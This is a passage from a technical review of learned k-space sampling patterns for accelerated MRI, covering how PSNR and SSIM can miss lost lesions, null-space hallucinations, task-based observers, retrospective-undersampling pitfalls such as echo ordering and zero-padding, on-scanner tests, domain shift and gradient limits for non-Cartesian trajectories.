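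SUNO, the scan-adaptive method, beat the best hand-designed mask by 0.6 dB on brain images at R = 8. By the same arithmetic, its images could lose about 20 such infarcts in a single brain before the two scores were equal. Losing three or four would cancel its 0.1 dB lead over the best learned fixed mask at R = 4. Benchmarks also average over patients, so if a method erased one infarct in one patient out of 100, the mean PSNR would fall by about 0.0003 dB.

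The 0.03 dB figure depends on the assumed value of $r$. At a PSNR of 32 dB, the root-mean-square error is about 2.5 per cent of the maximum brightness, so $r = 100$ corresponds to erasing a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 25 per cent of the maximum. That seems reasonable for a bright lesion. At 40 dB the rest of the image is more accurate, so erasing the same lesion gives $r = 625$ and lowers PSNR by about 0.19 dB. Mai and colleagues describe 0.03 dB as below the precision at which papers report PSNR, but many papers give two decimals, so the change would just show in the last digit.

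This bound is computed for the stated $f$ and $r$ and does not show how often networks erase lesions. The closest clinical observation in the review is a single case from a comparison of a two-minute brain protocol with a ten-minute one. Two neuroradiologists compared the protocols in 66 paired examinations, and the main diagnosis matched in 65. In the other, a possible small infarct was harder to see on the fast scan, which also used thicker slices.

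### Structure that the scan did not measure

Researchers often check a reconstruction by simulating the scan on the reconstructed image and comparing the result with the measured data. The relative mismatch is $\lVert A\hat x - y\rVert / \lVert y\rVert$, where $A$ is the scan written as a matrix (coil sensitivities, Fourier transform and sampling pattern), $\hat x$ is the reconstructed image and $y$ is the measured data. A small mismatch means the image is consistent with the data, but very different images can be consistent with the same data.

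If a single-coil scan skips every second line, signals from points half a field of view apart add together. An image that puts a patient's bright spot at the wrong one of two such points fits the measurements as well as the correct image does, because the sum is the same. Real scans use several coils and fully measure the centre of k-space, which would reveal such a crude error, but subtler errors can still cancel out in the measurements.

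The set of all changes that leave the data untouched is called the null space of $A$. Any reconstructed image can be split into two parts,

$$\hat x = A^{+}A\,\hat x + (I - A^{+}A)\,\hat x,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the best linear attempt to undo the scan. The measurements constrain the first part. The second part lies in the null space, so $A$ turns it into zero, and a network can put anything there without changing the data-consistency check. Everything in it comes from the training data or from a hand-written penalty. Much of it is usually right, which is why these images look so good.

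*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to define hallucinations. An ordinary error map shows every difference between the reconstruction and the true object, including those caused by noise or an inaccurate model of the scanner. The paper's "hallucination maps" treat the measured and unmeasured parts separately to isolate false structure that comes from the reconstruction method's prior assumptions.

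The "generalised" null space also includes changes to the image that affect the data too faintly to be detected above the noise. A tolerance sets how faint the effect must be. This broader definition matters for parallel imaging, where several coils with overlapping sensitivities can produce such faint effects.

The sampling pattern determines the null space, which for a single coil contains exactly the images built from unmeasured spatial frequencies. If a pattern skips many outer lines, the network has to infer fine edges. If the gaps are regular, it has to infer which of several positions a structure belongs in. Training a pattern for low average error puts the gaps where the network fills them best on typical images. A rare lesion barely affects that average, so training does little to discourage gaps that make the lesion hard to recover. This concern is based on the training objective,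 and testing it would require scans with known lesions.

Erasing a lesion completely is harder than the null-space argument might suggest. A compact lesion contributes to a wide range of k-space lines, including those in the densely sampled centre, so a network that must match the measured lines exactly can't remove every trace of it. The network can still blur the lesion, weaken its contrast, or reconstruct it as something else. A plain U-Net that only cleans up an aliased image doesn't have to match the measured lines, and a small lesion makes up so little of the data that a check against those lines would hardly change if the network erased it.

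Inspecting the null-space part requires the raw k-space data and the coil sensitivities. Commercial scanner software typically exports neither, and Mai and colleagues found no such inspection in the 263 studies they reviewed. Maps of the network's uncertainty are a partial substitute at best, since a network can assign low uncertainty to a region where it has removed a lesion.

### The sign of the error and the quality of the reference

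PSNR is calculated from squared errors, so it ignores whether an error makes the image brighter or darker. Darkening a bright lesion by 20 units until it disappears lowers PSNR exactly as much as brightening a healthy patch of the same size by 20 units, but the first error is a missed stroke and the second is a false alarm. Spreading the same total squared error thinly over the whole brain also gives the same PSNR, but would probably have no clinical effect.

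Mai and colleagues suggest a loss that treats the two directions differently:

$$\alpha \sum_{i \in \text{lesion}} \max(0,\, x_i - \hat x_i)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i \in \text{rest}} (\hat x_i - x_i)^2, \qquad \alpha \gg \beta.$$

The first sum counts only lesion pixels that come out too dark, and the large weight $\alpha$ penalises them heavily. This version suits bright lesions; for dark ones, such as microhaemorrhages, the sign would need to be reversed. The loss also needs an outline of every lesion in the training data. Some studies in the review already train with lesion-weighted losses, but none of them also had readers assess the images.

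PSNR and SSIM are also reliable only when the reference is correct and lines up with the reconstruction. That condition fails if the patient moves during the full scan. Even when the patient stays still, the reference contains noise, and a reconstruction can score lower for leaving that noise out. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition in image reconstruction, one team lost about 0.3 in SSIM by setting the air around the head to almost zero, although this made no clinical difference. A team in the previous year's competition had trained a separate model to put the background noise back in.

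### How well do the scores match radiologists' opinions?

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) also compares SSIM with radiologists' rankings. Eight groups submitted reconstructions of retrospectively undersampled brain scans, and the organisers used SSIM to pick three finalists in each of three tracks. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists on six cases per track by how well each image showed the pathology, with the fully sampled scan as the reference. All the teams in a track worked from the same kind of nearly evenly spaced mask, so the results compare reconstruction methods, not sampling patterns.

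| Track | Mean SSIM of the finalists | Mean radiologist rank, same order (1 is best) | Agreement among radiologists (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4 | 0.964, 0.960, 0.959 | 1.36, 2.22, 1.94 | 0.457 |
| R = 8 | 0.952, 0.944, 0.942 | 1.28, 2.28, 2.25 | 0.386 |
| R = 4, scanners from other manufacturers | 0.940, 0.930, 0.913 | 1.11, 1.97, 2.78 | 0.781 |

Kendall's W measures how similarly the radiologists ranked the images, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), not how well SSIM matched their rankings. The low values at R = 4 and R = 8 come mainly from the teams in second and third place, whose SSIMs were almost identical. In both tracks the radiologists ranked those two teams in the opposite order to SSIM, though only narrowly at R = 8. In the third track the SSIMs were further apart, and the radiologists agreed with each other much more.

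In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists. But the finalists were chosen by SSIM, so the challenge could not reveal a method that radiologists liked despite its low SSIM ranking.

SSIM was much less useful for deciding whether an image was good enough. At R = 8 the winner scored 0.952, only 0.012 below the winner at R = 4, yet several radiologists said that none of the R = 8 images would be acceptable. Some images with high SSIM contained false anatomy. One network added a nonexistent vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. In some cases a network made an abnormality look like a normal vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface), which is especially dangerous because nothing on the image would prompt a second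 look.

Few studies compare fidelity scores with readers' assessments. Mai and colleagues found that only 18 of their 263 brain studies (6.8 per cent) recorded both a fidelity score, such as PSNR, and a reader assessment on the same data. None reported a rank correlation between a pixel-based score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments for deep-learning reconstruction. The figure of 18 is a minimum because the team identified scores from titles, abstracts and index terms. It found a fidelity score in only 84 studies, which must be an undercount for this field. The count of 57 studies with human readers is more reliable because the team confirmed it from the full text. However, it rated many of those studies at high or unclear risk of bias.

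Among 80 studies of generative networks, 39 per cent recorded hallucination or instability as a problem, but only 11 per cent had readers assess the images. The public datasets make this hard to fix because none of the 11 that the studies named was curated for acute stroke or haemorrhage. A reader study can't show whether a method preserves acute strokes if the scans don't contain any.

Researchers have tried to train a better score on radiologists' choices. In *Incorporating Radiologist Knowledge Into MRI Quality Metrics for Machine Learning*, Tang, Eisenmenger and colleagues (2025) made two degraded copies of each of 2,916 fastMRI brain slices, adding random amounts of blur, noise, missing data and simulated motion. Seven radiologists chose the copy with higher diagnostic quality or said the two were similar. Mean squared error predicted the majority choice 70.3 per cent of the time, and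 SSIM 66.7 per cent. Two networks trained on the choices reached 75.2 and 79.2 per cent. SSIM may have been at a disadvantage because the team only used pairs with fairly similar SSIMs.

Pairs of radiologists agreed only about 61.5 per cent of the time, which shows how much preference varies between experts. The figure doesn't mean that the networks outperformed radiologists, because the networks had to match a majority vote, which is more stable than one person's opinion.

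When Tang and colleagues used the more accurate network to train a denoiser, the images came out blocky and blurred, probably because the network had learned features that predicted the rankings without capturing what makes an image good. The less accurate network worked well for denoising and reconstruction. Neither network's score measures whether a particular disease is visible, because the radiologists judged overall quality on artificially damaged images.

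How closely an image-quality score tracks radiologists' confidence can depend on the diagnostic question. In *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*, Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025) undersampled FLAIR scans, a type of MRI, by factors of up to 7. The scans came from 16 patients with confirmed or suspected stroke and two healthy volunteers. Three neuroradiologists judged whether there was an acute stroke and how much chronic damage there was, and rated their confidence. The rank correlation between SSIM, an image-quality score, and confidence was 0.50 for chronic damage but 0.05 for acute stroke.

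The second figure is low because the acceleration had no effect on the acute diagnosis. The radiologists also had unaccelerated diffusion-weighted images, which show acute strokes very clearly, and they got every case right at every acceleration factor. SSIM kept falling while their performance stayed the same. An image-quality score can therefore overstate clinical harm as well as hide it.

### Measuring the task directly

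Task-based measurement is an intermediate step between image scores and full reader studies. Researchers choose a specific question, such as whether a 5 mm lesion is present, and measure how often an observer answers correctly. They usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the observer rates a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The observer can be a person or a "model observer", a computer program that does the same task. The idea is decades old, but Mai and colleagues found no model observers in the 263 studies they reviewed, although their search terms did not specifically target model observers.

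Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, built one at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The task tests resolution: does the image contain one short line or two separate dots? If a reconstruction blurs two dots together, the observer can no longer tell. The study worked like this:

1. A generative model produced synthetic brain slices, and software inserted a line or a pair of dots into the white matter.
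2. A simulated eight-coil scanner measured each slice in full and with Poisson-disc patterns at R = 4.9 and R = 16.4.
3. Two methods reconstructed the undersampled data. One was a plain inverse Fourier transform with the coil images combined, and the other added a U-Net to clean up the result.
4. A neural network learned to tell lines from pairs of dots, with separate training for each method and acceleration. The team trained it only on signals that a human reader could identify perfectly, so that it would not learn to use clues invisible to people.

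The U-Net raised PSNR from 28.4 to 33.9 dB at R = 4.9, and from 26.6 to 33.5 dB at R = 16.4. At R = 4.9, it improved task performance over the plain method for short signals, but the observer's AUROC was still about 25 per cent lower than with the full scan for 4 mm signals and 5 per cent lower for 5 mm signals. At R = 16.4, these losses were about 40 and 10 per cent, and the U-Net was no better on the task than the plain method at most signal lengths, although its PSNR was almost 7 dB higher. In one example, it made a line look like two dots, although its image had the higher PSNR and SSIM.

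However, the human readers in the same study benefited more from the U-Net than the model observer did. Four trained non-physician readers compared pairs of images with signals of 5 to 8 mm. At R = 16.4, they chose correctly 96 per cent of the time with the U-Net and 89 per cent with the plain method, while the observer scored 96 and 95 per cent. Yu and colleagues had decided in advance to count the observer as similar to people if the difference was within 10 percentage points, a margin wider than the readers' whole gain from the U-Net. So for choosing between these two reconstructions, PSNR matched the readers' results better than the observer did. The team also did not compare the observer with people at 4 mm, where the largest losses occurred.

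The study has other limitations. The U-Net is a simple one that doesn't enforce agreement with the measured data, and unrolled networks might do better. The study used synthetic brains and an artificial task. The signals were brighter at R = 16.4 than at R = 4.9, so the results at the two accelerations are not directly comparable. Testing for a real disease would require a realistic model of both the lesion and the normal variation around it, which is much harder to build than lines and dots.

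The study used only Poisson-disc sampling, but the same design could compare sampling patterns. Researchers would insert the same lesions into the same raw data, apply a learned pattern and a well-tuned hand-designed one, retrain the reconstruction network for each, and plot AUROC against lesion size. This would show how small lesions can get before detection worsens with each pattern, which a difference in PSNR does not indicate.

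### What PSNR and SSIM are good for

PSNR and SSIM take a fraction of a second to compute, need no radiologist, and give the same result every time. Training a learned pattern may involve thousands of candidate masks, more than any panel of readers could rate. The scores are also reasonable for ruling out clearly bad options. LOUPE scored almost 14 dB higher than uniformly random points, a difference anyone would see. In the fastMRI challenge, SSIM ranked the finalists in the same order as the radiologists did in the track where the finalists' scores were furthest apart.

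The correlation of 0.50 that Pryde's team found is moderate and applies to one task. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that PSNR and SSIM correlate strongly with the quality radiologists perceive, but it cites earlier work for this. *Agreement of image quality metrics with radiological evaluation* (2025) notes that no score is sensitive to every type of artefact, and that without a standard, researchers may pick the score that favours their method.

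The scores are better suited to detecting whether a system has changed. White, Shur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control*, scanned 58 rectal MRI patients with both a conventional sequence and a faster one that used AI reconstruction. They used the first 50 patients to set the normal range of each score. They then altered the AI settings as a software update might, for example by making the denoising stronger or weaker. Scores that compared the two images of the same patient, including PSNR and SSIM, moved outside the normal range, while scores computed from a single image were less sensitive. Radiologists had already assessed the original settings, so a hospital could use such a check to decide when to ask them to look again.

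Mai and colleagues suggest an improvement that needs no new data. Researchers who claim that their method preserves small lesions could use the formula to calculate and report how much PSNR would fall if the method erased the smallest one. Readers could then compare that drop with the reported gain.

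## Do gains found in simulation survive on a real scanner?

In on-scanner tests of AutoSamp, BJORK and a brain-mapping method called LARO, learned patterns gave better images than hand-designed ones. But the tests were small and didn't include PSNR scores for the scanner images, so they don't show how much of the gain found in simulation remained. Nearly all the decibel figures for learned patterns come from retrospective undersampling, which differs from a real fast scan in ways a mask doesn't capture.

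### The order of the lines

A mask lists the lines to measure but not their order. A fast (or turbo) spin-echo scan reads one line from each of several echoes after an excitation, and the order matters a lot because the signal fades from one echo to the next. The time constant of this decay, T2, differs between tissues, which produces the contrast in a T2-weighted image.

*Self-supervised Deep Unrolled Model with Implicit Neural Representation Regularization for Accelerating MRI* (2025) includes a real scan of this type, a 3-tesla acquisition with eight echoes per excitation and a random mask that keeps 48 of 384 lines (12.5 per cent). The same mask allows about 10^58 ways of dividing the 48 lines into six ordered trains of eight.

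A smaller example shows the effect of this choice. Suppose a complete scan has 64 lines, numbered from −32 to 31 with line 0 at the centre, and reads eight lines per excitation at 10 ms intervals. A mask at R = 4 keeps 16 lines: 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28 on one side, and −1, −2, −4, −7, −11, −16, −22 and −29 on the other. The fast scan needs two excitations, so each echo time gets two lines. The table gives two possible orders and the signal left in tissue with a T2 of 80 ms.

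| Echo | Time (ms) | Signal left | Lines, centre first | Lines, sweeping across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.88 | 0, −1 | −29, −22 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.78 | 1, −2 | −16, −11 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.69 | 3, −4 | −7, −4 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.61 | 6, −7 | −2, −1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.54 | 10, −11 | 0, 1 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.47 | 15, −16 | 3, 6 |
| 7 | 70 | 0.42 | 21, −22 | 10, 15 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.37 | 28, −29 | 21, 28 |

The contrast depends largely on when the scanner reads line 0. If the tissue lies next to fluid that starts with the same signal but has a T2 of 2,000 ms, the fluid comes out about 13 per cent brighter than the tissue when the centre is read first, and about 82 per cent brighter with the sweep. A radiologist would call these two different types of image, even though the mask is identical.

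The order in which the scanner reads the lines also affects sharpness. If it reads the centre first, the tissue has only 42 per cent of the signal it had at line 0 by the time the scanner reaches the outermost lines, which weakens fine detail and blurs the tissue in the image.

Retrospective undersampling misrepresents signal decay because it deletes lines from a complete scan, which has different timing from the fast scan. The complete scan needs eight excitations, so in centre-first order its first echo covers the eight central lines, its second echo covers the next four on each side, and so on. It reads line 10 at 30 ms, but the real fast scan reads it at 50 ms, when the signal is 22 per cent weaker. The same is true of eight of the 16 lines in the mask. The simulated fast scan therefore looks sharper than the real one would.

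This happens in realistic scans too. A fastMRI mask for 320 lines at R = 4 keeps about 26 lines in the centre. With 16 echoes per excitation, a complete scan takes 20 excitations and could read those 26 lines within two echo times. The R = 4 scan has only five excitations, so it needs at least six echo times.

The scanner's software therefore needs an ordered list of the points to acquire. For *The CALIPR framework for highly accelerated myelin water imaging*, researchers modified the software of a 3-tesla Philips scanner to read files that list, in order, the points to acquire at each echo time.

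### Jumps between distant lines

The scanner selects a line by pulsing a magnetic gradient coil, and lines further from the centre need stronger pulses. A random order might put line 28 straight after line −29, so a strong pulse in one direction would be followed by a strong pulse in the other. Rapidly changing gradients induce eddy currents in the scanner's metal parts. These currents create small stray magnetic fields that disturb the phase of the signal and cause artefacts in the image.

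Zhang, Spincemaille and colleagues (2022), in *LARO*, dealt with this problem for quantitative susceptibility mapping, which measures how strongly tissue responds to a magnetic field and can reveal iron deposits. Their 3D scan measures one point at each of ten echo times after every excitation, and each echo time has its own learned mask. To keep the jumps small, the software does the following for each mask:

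1. It sorts the points by their angle around the centre of k-space and cuts them into 11 wedges of 188 points.
2. Within each wedge, it sorts the points by distance from the centre.
3. Each excitation then takes the point with the same rank in the same wedge from all ten masks. These points lie close together, so the gradients change little between echoes.

*On Retrospective k-space Subsampling schemes For Deep MRI Reconstruction* (2023) found that scattered Cartesian patterns gave better reconstructions than whole lines, but it notes that the large gradient switches they need could make the real scan longer. If they do, patterns compared at equal R would not have equal scan times.

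Researchers could build some of these effects into the training simulation. Alkan and colleagues suggest doing this for AutoSamp with signal decay, motion and magnetic field distortions, but they left it to future work.

### Data that only look raw

Deleting lines from a complete scan at least starts from real measurements. Because raw data are scarce, some studies start from finished images instead and compute simulated k-space from them with a Fourier transform. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can make results look much better than they are.

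The main problem is zero-padding. Scanner software often surrounds the measured k-space with zeros to make a larger, smoother image. It then combines the coil images into one image of positive brightness values, which puts small non-zero numbers into the padded area. Transforming this image back to k-space gives a grid that looks fully measured, but the real measurements are all in the middle. A mask that is denser near the centre therefore selects mostly real data.

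When the grid was padded to twice its size, a mask with a nominal R of 6 had an effective R of 4.1 if it moderately favoured the centre and 2.6 if it strongly favoured it. Shimron and colleagues also trained and tested three reconstruction methods, compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds images from a learned set of small patches) and the unrolled network MoDL, on fastMRI knee scans at R = 4, with and without this padding. For the same method, padding cut the error by 26 to 42 per cent. Commercial scanners often pad twofold by default.

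JPEG compression has a similar effect because it simplifies the images before the test. In one example, the default compression level lowered the error by 30 per cent, although the reconstructions looked the same. The inflated scores also don't carry over to real use. When a network trained on padded data received unpadded data, its performance dropped by 47 per cent.

Researchers sometimes argue that the bias is harmless if they only want to compare methods, because it affects all of them. For sampling patterns, Shimron and colleagues' own numbers contradict this. At R = 4 the mask that favoured the centre more strongly had the lower error in every test, and converting the errors to decibels shows how its lead changed:

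| Reconstruction | Lead without padding | Lead with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 0.8 dB | 1.9 dB |
| Dictionary learning | 1.7 dB | 2.4 dB |
| MoDL | 1.2 dB | 1.5 dB |

Padding adds 0.3 to 1.1 dB to the apparent benefit of one mask over another, which is as large as many of the gains learned patterns show over good hand-designed ones. A learned mask could benefit even more, since training would reward it for avoiding the padded area. If padding doubles the grid in both directions, measured data fill a quarter of it. A mask with a nominal R of 6 could then put all its points in that quarter and have an effective R of 1.5.

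Shimron and colleagues recommend checking k-space for a padded border, cropping it, and reporting every processing step. In their 2024 review, Heckel and colleagues repeat the warning and note that raw data are still scarce and expensive to collect. More data are now available for low-field scanners, including M4Raw, a public collection of raw brain scans from a 0.3-tesla scanner. It includes three repetitions of each scan because low-field signals are weak and averaging reduces the noise.

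Oved and Shimron (2026) used M4Raw to learn a separate mask for each repetition in *NexOP*. For T1-weighted scans at R = 5, the method measured about 30 per cent of k-space in the first repetition, 20 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. It scored better than five alternatives with the same reconstruction design at every acceleration tested. However, the masks are scattered points and the M4Raw scans are 2D, so the masks would not have shortened these scans on any scanner. The method in *Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (November 2026) also chose its masks for existing M4Raw scans.

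### Learned patterns on real scanners

Researchers have run at least four learned patterns on scanners. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested the curved paths from *B-Spline Parameterized Joint Optimization of Reconstruction and K-Space Trajectories (BJORK)* on a water-filled test object (phantom) and in people. Schilt (2024) ran a BJORK pattern on a scanner from a different manufacturer for a master's thesis at the University of Twente, *Accelerating MRI with optimized sampling patterns in Pulseq*. Pulseq is an open format for writing pulse sequences.

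| Test | Scanner | People | R | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkan and colleagues, AutoSamp, knee | GE, 3 T | Number not stated | 10 and 20 | Poisson-disc pattern in the same sequence | Sharper, judged by eye |
| Wang and colleagues, BJORK, head | GE, 3 T | Number not stated | 10 | Radial spokes and SPARKLING | Fewer artefacts, judged by eye |
| Zhang and colleagues, LARO, brain | GE, 3 T | 10 healthy volunteers | 8 | Hand-designed variable-density pattern | Sharper, with more accurate tissue values |
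| Schilt, BJORK pattern | Siemens, 1.5 T | Phantom and in vivo | Not stated | No state-of-the-art sequence | The pattern ran, but its advantage is unknown |

Of the three published papers, only LARO states how many volunteers it had. There were ten, all healthy, with an average age of 28. None of the three reports running its learned pattern on a patient.

The AutoSamp test shows why nobody has a decibel figure for the gain on a real scanner. The knee scans took 5 minutes 18 seconds at R = 10 and 2 minutes 40 seconds at R = 20. A complete scan would have taken over 53 minutes, too long for most people to keep still, so Alkan and colleagues had no reference image to score against. They found the improvement especially clear at R = 20 with the neural network, although the simulated gain was much smaller there than at R = 10. The same team designed the pattern, chose the few representative images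 and judged them.

Wang and colleagues trained BJORK on fast spin-echo scans from Siemens machines, then tested it on a GE machine with a gradient-echo sequence, a different and noisier type, without retraining the network. The learned path still gave fewer artefacts than radial spokes or SPARKLING, which spreads samples along curves to match a chosen density without training on images. It also improved images reconstructed with compressed sensing, so the benefit did not depend on the network. The team had a complete radial scan as a reference but published only images of the comparison, not scores. They also had to measure the path the scanner actually followed, because gradient errors push curved paths off course.

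LARO comes closest to measuring whether the gain held. The complete scan takes 9 minutes 30 seconds and the R = 8 scan takes 1 minute 20 seconds. LARO compared three patterns on the scanner: a hand-designed one, one learned mask for all ten echo times, and a separate learned mask for each echo time. The reference was the scanner's standard protocol at R = 2. In one volunteer, the sharpness of small fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels was 0.011 with the hand-designed pattern, 0.025 with the single learned mask and 0.041 with the separate masks, the same ranking as in the simulations.

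However, the R = 2 reference scored only 0.027. A method that scores above the reference could be recovering real detail, but it could also be exaggerating contrast. The measurements of larger regions are more reassuring. With the first two patterns, the network underestimated susceptibility in four regions, including the substantia nigra and the cerebral cortex. These errors shrank or disappeared with a separate mask for each echo time.

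Schilt's thesis shows that a learned pattern can move from one manufacturer's scanner to another's. She reports that eddy currents most likely affected the images, and that measuring the real acceleration would require a comparison with state-of-the-art sequences.

Work on other methods gives some reason to expect rankings to carry over from simulation to a real scanner better than absolute image quality does. *Validation and Generalizability of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods for Undersampled MRI* (2022) compared reconstruction networks on real and simulated fast scans. The real scans gave images with spatial distortions and local changes in contrast, but the networks ranked in the same order. However, this evidence is about reconstruction networks that all received the same data, whereas changing the sampling pattern also changes the timing of the scan.

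*T2‐Weighted Imaging of Water, Fat and Silicone* compared only hand-designed patterns. In simulation, two irregular patterns beat evenly spaced lines by a median of 2 to 7 dB. On the scanner at R = 6, the improvement held up well for the pattern that varied the lines between echo times, which gave the sharpest images. The other pattern, which only sampled the centre more densely, caused blurring and background noise.

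A better test would scan the same person once completely, once with the learned pattern, and once with a well-tuned hand-designed pattern of the same duration. Researchers could then delete the lines that each fast pattern skips from the complete scan and compare the result with the real fast scan. The difference would show how much the simulation overstates each pattern's performance. This test is impractical for 3D knee scans, but LARO's complete scan takes less than ten minutes and the 2D scans in fastMRI take three to four.

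### Other scanners, coils and body parts

When a sampling pattern that works on one scanner is used on another, the data may differ. This difference, called domain shift, can affect the pattern and the reconstruction network separately.

LARO's results separate the transfer of the network from that of the sampling pattern fairly well. Zhang and colleagues trained on a GE scanner and simulated R = 8 scans from data acquired with other settings. Data from a second GE scanner with a different head coil produced no visible artefacts, and smaller voxels added moderate noise. Data from a Siemens scanner produced heavy aliasing with both the learned and hand-designed patterns, but the learned patterns still gave better images on every test set. The pattern's advantage therefore carried over to the Siemens data even though the network did not transfer. These tests used complete scans of a single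 volunteer.

A change of anatomy is a bigger obstacle. Alkan and colleagues applied a pattern learned on brains to knee scans. The PSNRs below are in dB, and those in the middle column come from a network they fine-tuned on knees.

| R | Learned on knees | Learned on brains, network fine-tuned | Poisson-disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.24 | 39.00 | 39.75 |
| 10 | 35.95 | 32.05 | 33.94 |
| 15 | 33.87 | 31.38 | 33.13 |
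| 20 | 33.03 | 30.25 | 32.33 |

On knee scans, the pattern trained on brain data did worse than the hand-designed pattern at every acceleration factor, by 0.8 to 2.1 dB. This may be partly because the knee scans left out the corners of k-space and the brain scans did not, so a brain pattern can waste samples on corners where the knee data are empty. The brain training set also included only four people. A hospital that used a learned pattern would need one for each body part, or evidence that a shared pattern works.

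Contrast seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues trained BJORK paths on one contrast, tested them on the others in fastMRI after fine-tuning the network, and found little difference.

The coil model has a small effect. Alkan and colleagues learned patterns with two programs for estimating coil sensitivities. Switching programs between training and testing lowered SSIM from 0.988 to 0.975 at R = 5 and made almost no difference at R = 15.

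### From high field to low field

Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025), in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, tested a larger shift. They trained a U-Net and a vision transformer on fastMRI brain scans, which come from 1.5- and 3-tesla scanners, and tested them on M4Raw at 0.3 tesla. They compared fixed patterns with learned ones at a nominal R of 4. The table shows the learned pattern's gain over the fixed one, in decibels.

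| Sampling | Network | Gain on fastMRI | Gain on M4Raw | Gain on M4Raw, trained with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Transformer | 0.77 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Cartesian | U-Net | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Radial | Transformer | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Radial | U-Net | 5.15 | 4.38 | 2.84 |

Without the random shifts, the learned patterns kept at least 80 per cent of their advantage on the low-field data. The gain varied a lot between slices. For the transformer with Cartesian sampling, its standard deviation was 0.78 dB, so the fixed mask probably did better on about one slice in five.

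The last column is for models trained with randomly shifted sampling positions, which should make a network less dependent on exact positions. With this training, the learned mask's Cartesian advantage mostly vanished. For the transformer, this happened because the learned mask got about 0.7 dB worse. Wattad and colleagues report that the shifts improved the transformer's fixed-mask result by only 0.04 dB. In their Cartesian tests, the best option on M4Raw for both networks was a learned mask trained without added noise.

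The large radial gains partly reflect a weak baseline. The fixed pattern had 16 spokes of 1,600 points each, which is a quarter of the points on a 320 × 320 grid and so gives R = 4. But a Cartesian scan of that grid would need 320 lines, and Wang and colleagues, who count 32 spokes instead of 320 as R = 10 for BJORK, would call this R = 20. Sixteen straight spokes leave wide gaps in outer k-space, so almost any curve that bends into them should help. For the Cartesian tests, the paper describes the fixed mask only as "variable density or uniform", and results from those two can differ by more than the reported gain.

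The simulation is also further from a real scan than the use of two raw datasets suggests. Wattad and colleagues combined the coil images into one image, enlarged the M4Raw images from 256 × 256 to 320 × 320 pixels, and computed new k-space data from the result. Combining the coils removes the differences between them, which are a large part of the shift between scanners. The processing also resembles the kind that Shimron and colleagues warned about. According to Oved and Shimron, the M4Raw scanner measured 195 phase-encoding lines and 256 points along each line. A mask that keeps 80 of 320 simulated lines could therefore have an effective R as low as 2.4 or 3.2, depending on its direction, if all 80 fell where the scanner measured data. Masks that favour the centre would benefit most, so some of the learned Cartesian advantage on M4Raw could come from the enlargement.

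The study covers only brains and reports only PSNR. Wattad and colleagues expect the benefit to extend to other body parts because the physics is the same, but AutoSamp's brain pattern did badly on knees. Repeating the study with the public raw M4Raw data, keeping the four coils separate and using the original 195 lines, would remove the problems with the coils and the enlarged grid.

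## What changes when the learned pattern is non-Cartesian?

A learned Cartesian pattern changes only which straight lines the scanner reads, while a non-Cartesian one changes the path of each readout, which gives the algorithm much more freedom. But small errors in the scanner's magnetic fields, which usually do little harm when every line runs in the same direction, can badly degrade an image made from spokes or curves.

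### Speed limits in k-space

The scanner moves through k-space by running current through gradient coils, which make the magnetic field vary across the body. Its position at time $t$ is

$$k(t) = \bar\gamma \int_0^t G(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad \bar\gamma = 42.58\ \text{MHz per tesla},$$

where $G$ is the gradient strength. The speed along the path is therefore $\bar\gamma G$, and the acceleration is $\bar\gamma S$, where $S$ is the slew rate (how fast the gradient changes).

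For BJORK, the method from Fessler's group that learns curved 2D paths, Wang and colleagues capped the gradient at 26.7 mT/m and the slew rate at 150 T/m/s. With their 22 cm field of view, neighbouring grid points in k-space are 1/0.22 = 4.5 cycles per metre apart. The scanner samples every 4 microseconds, and at full gradient strength the path advances one grid step in that time, so a stronger gradient would leave gaps between consecutive samples.

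Each spoke has 1,280 samples but needs only 320 grid steps to cross k-space, so a straight spoke uses a quarter of the top speed. A learned path can use the remaining speed to swing from side to side and cover the space between spokes. The slew rate limits how tight the swings can be, because the smallest turning radius is $\bar\gamma G^2/S$. That is about 3 grid steps at the straight spoke's speed but about 45 at top speed, so the path must slow down to turn tightly.

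Nerves set another limit. Changing gradients induce electric fields in the body, which can cause tingling or muscle twitches. Wang, Nielsen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic optimization of three-dimensional non-Cartesian sampling trajectory*, extended BJORK to 3D scans under the name SNOPY and added a model of this effect:

$$R(t) = \frac{1}{s_{\min}} \int_0^t \frac{c\, s(\tau)}{(c+t-\tau)^2}\,d\tau .$$

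Here $s$ is the slew rate, and $s_{\min}$ and the time constant $c$ depend on the scanner. If the slew rate stays constant for time $T$, the formula reduces to $R = (s/s_{\min})\,T/(T+c)$. A short burst therefore stimulates nerves less than a long ramp at the same slew rate, so smoothing the long ramps can make a scan more comfortable.

### Learning a curve that the scanner can follow

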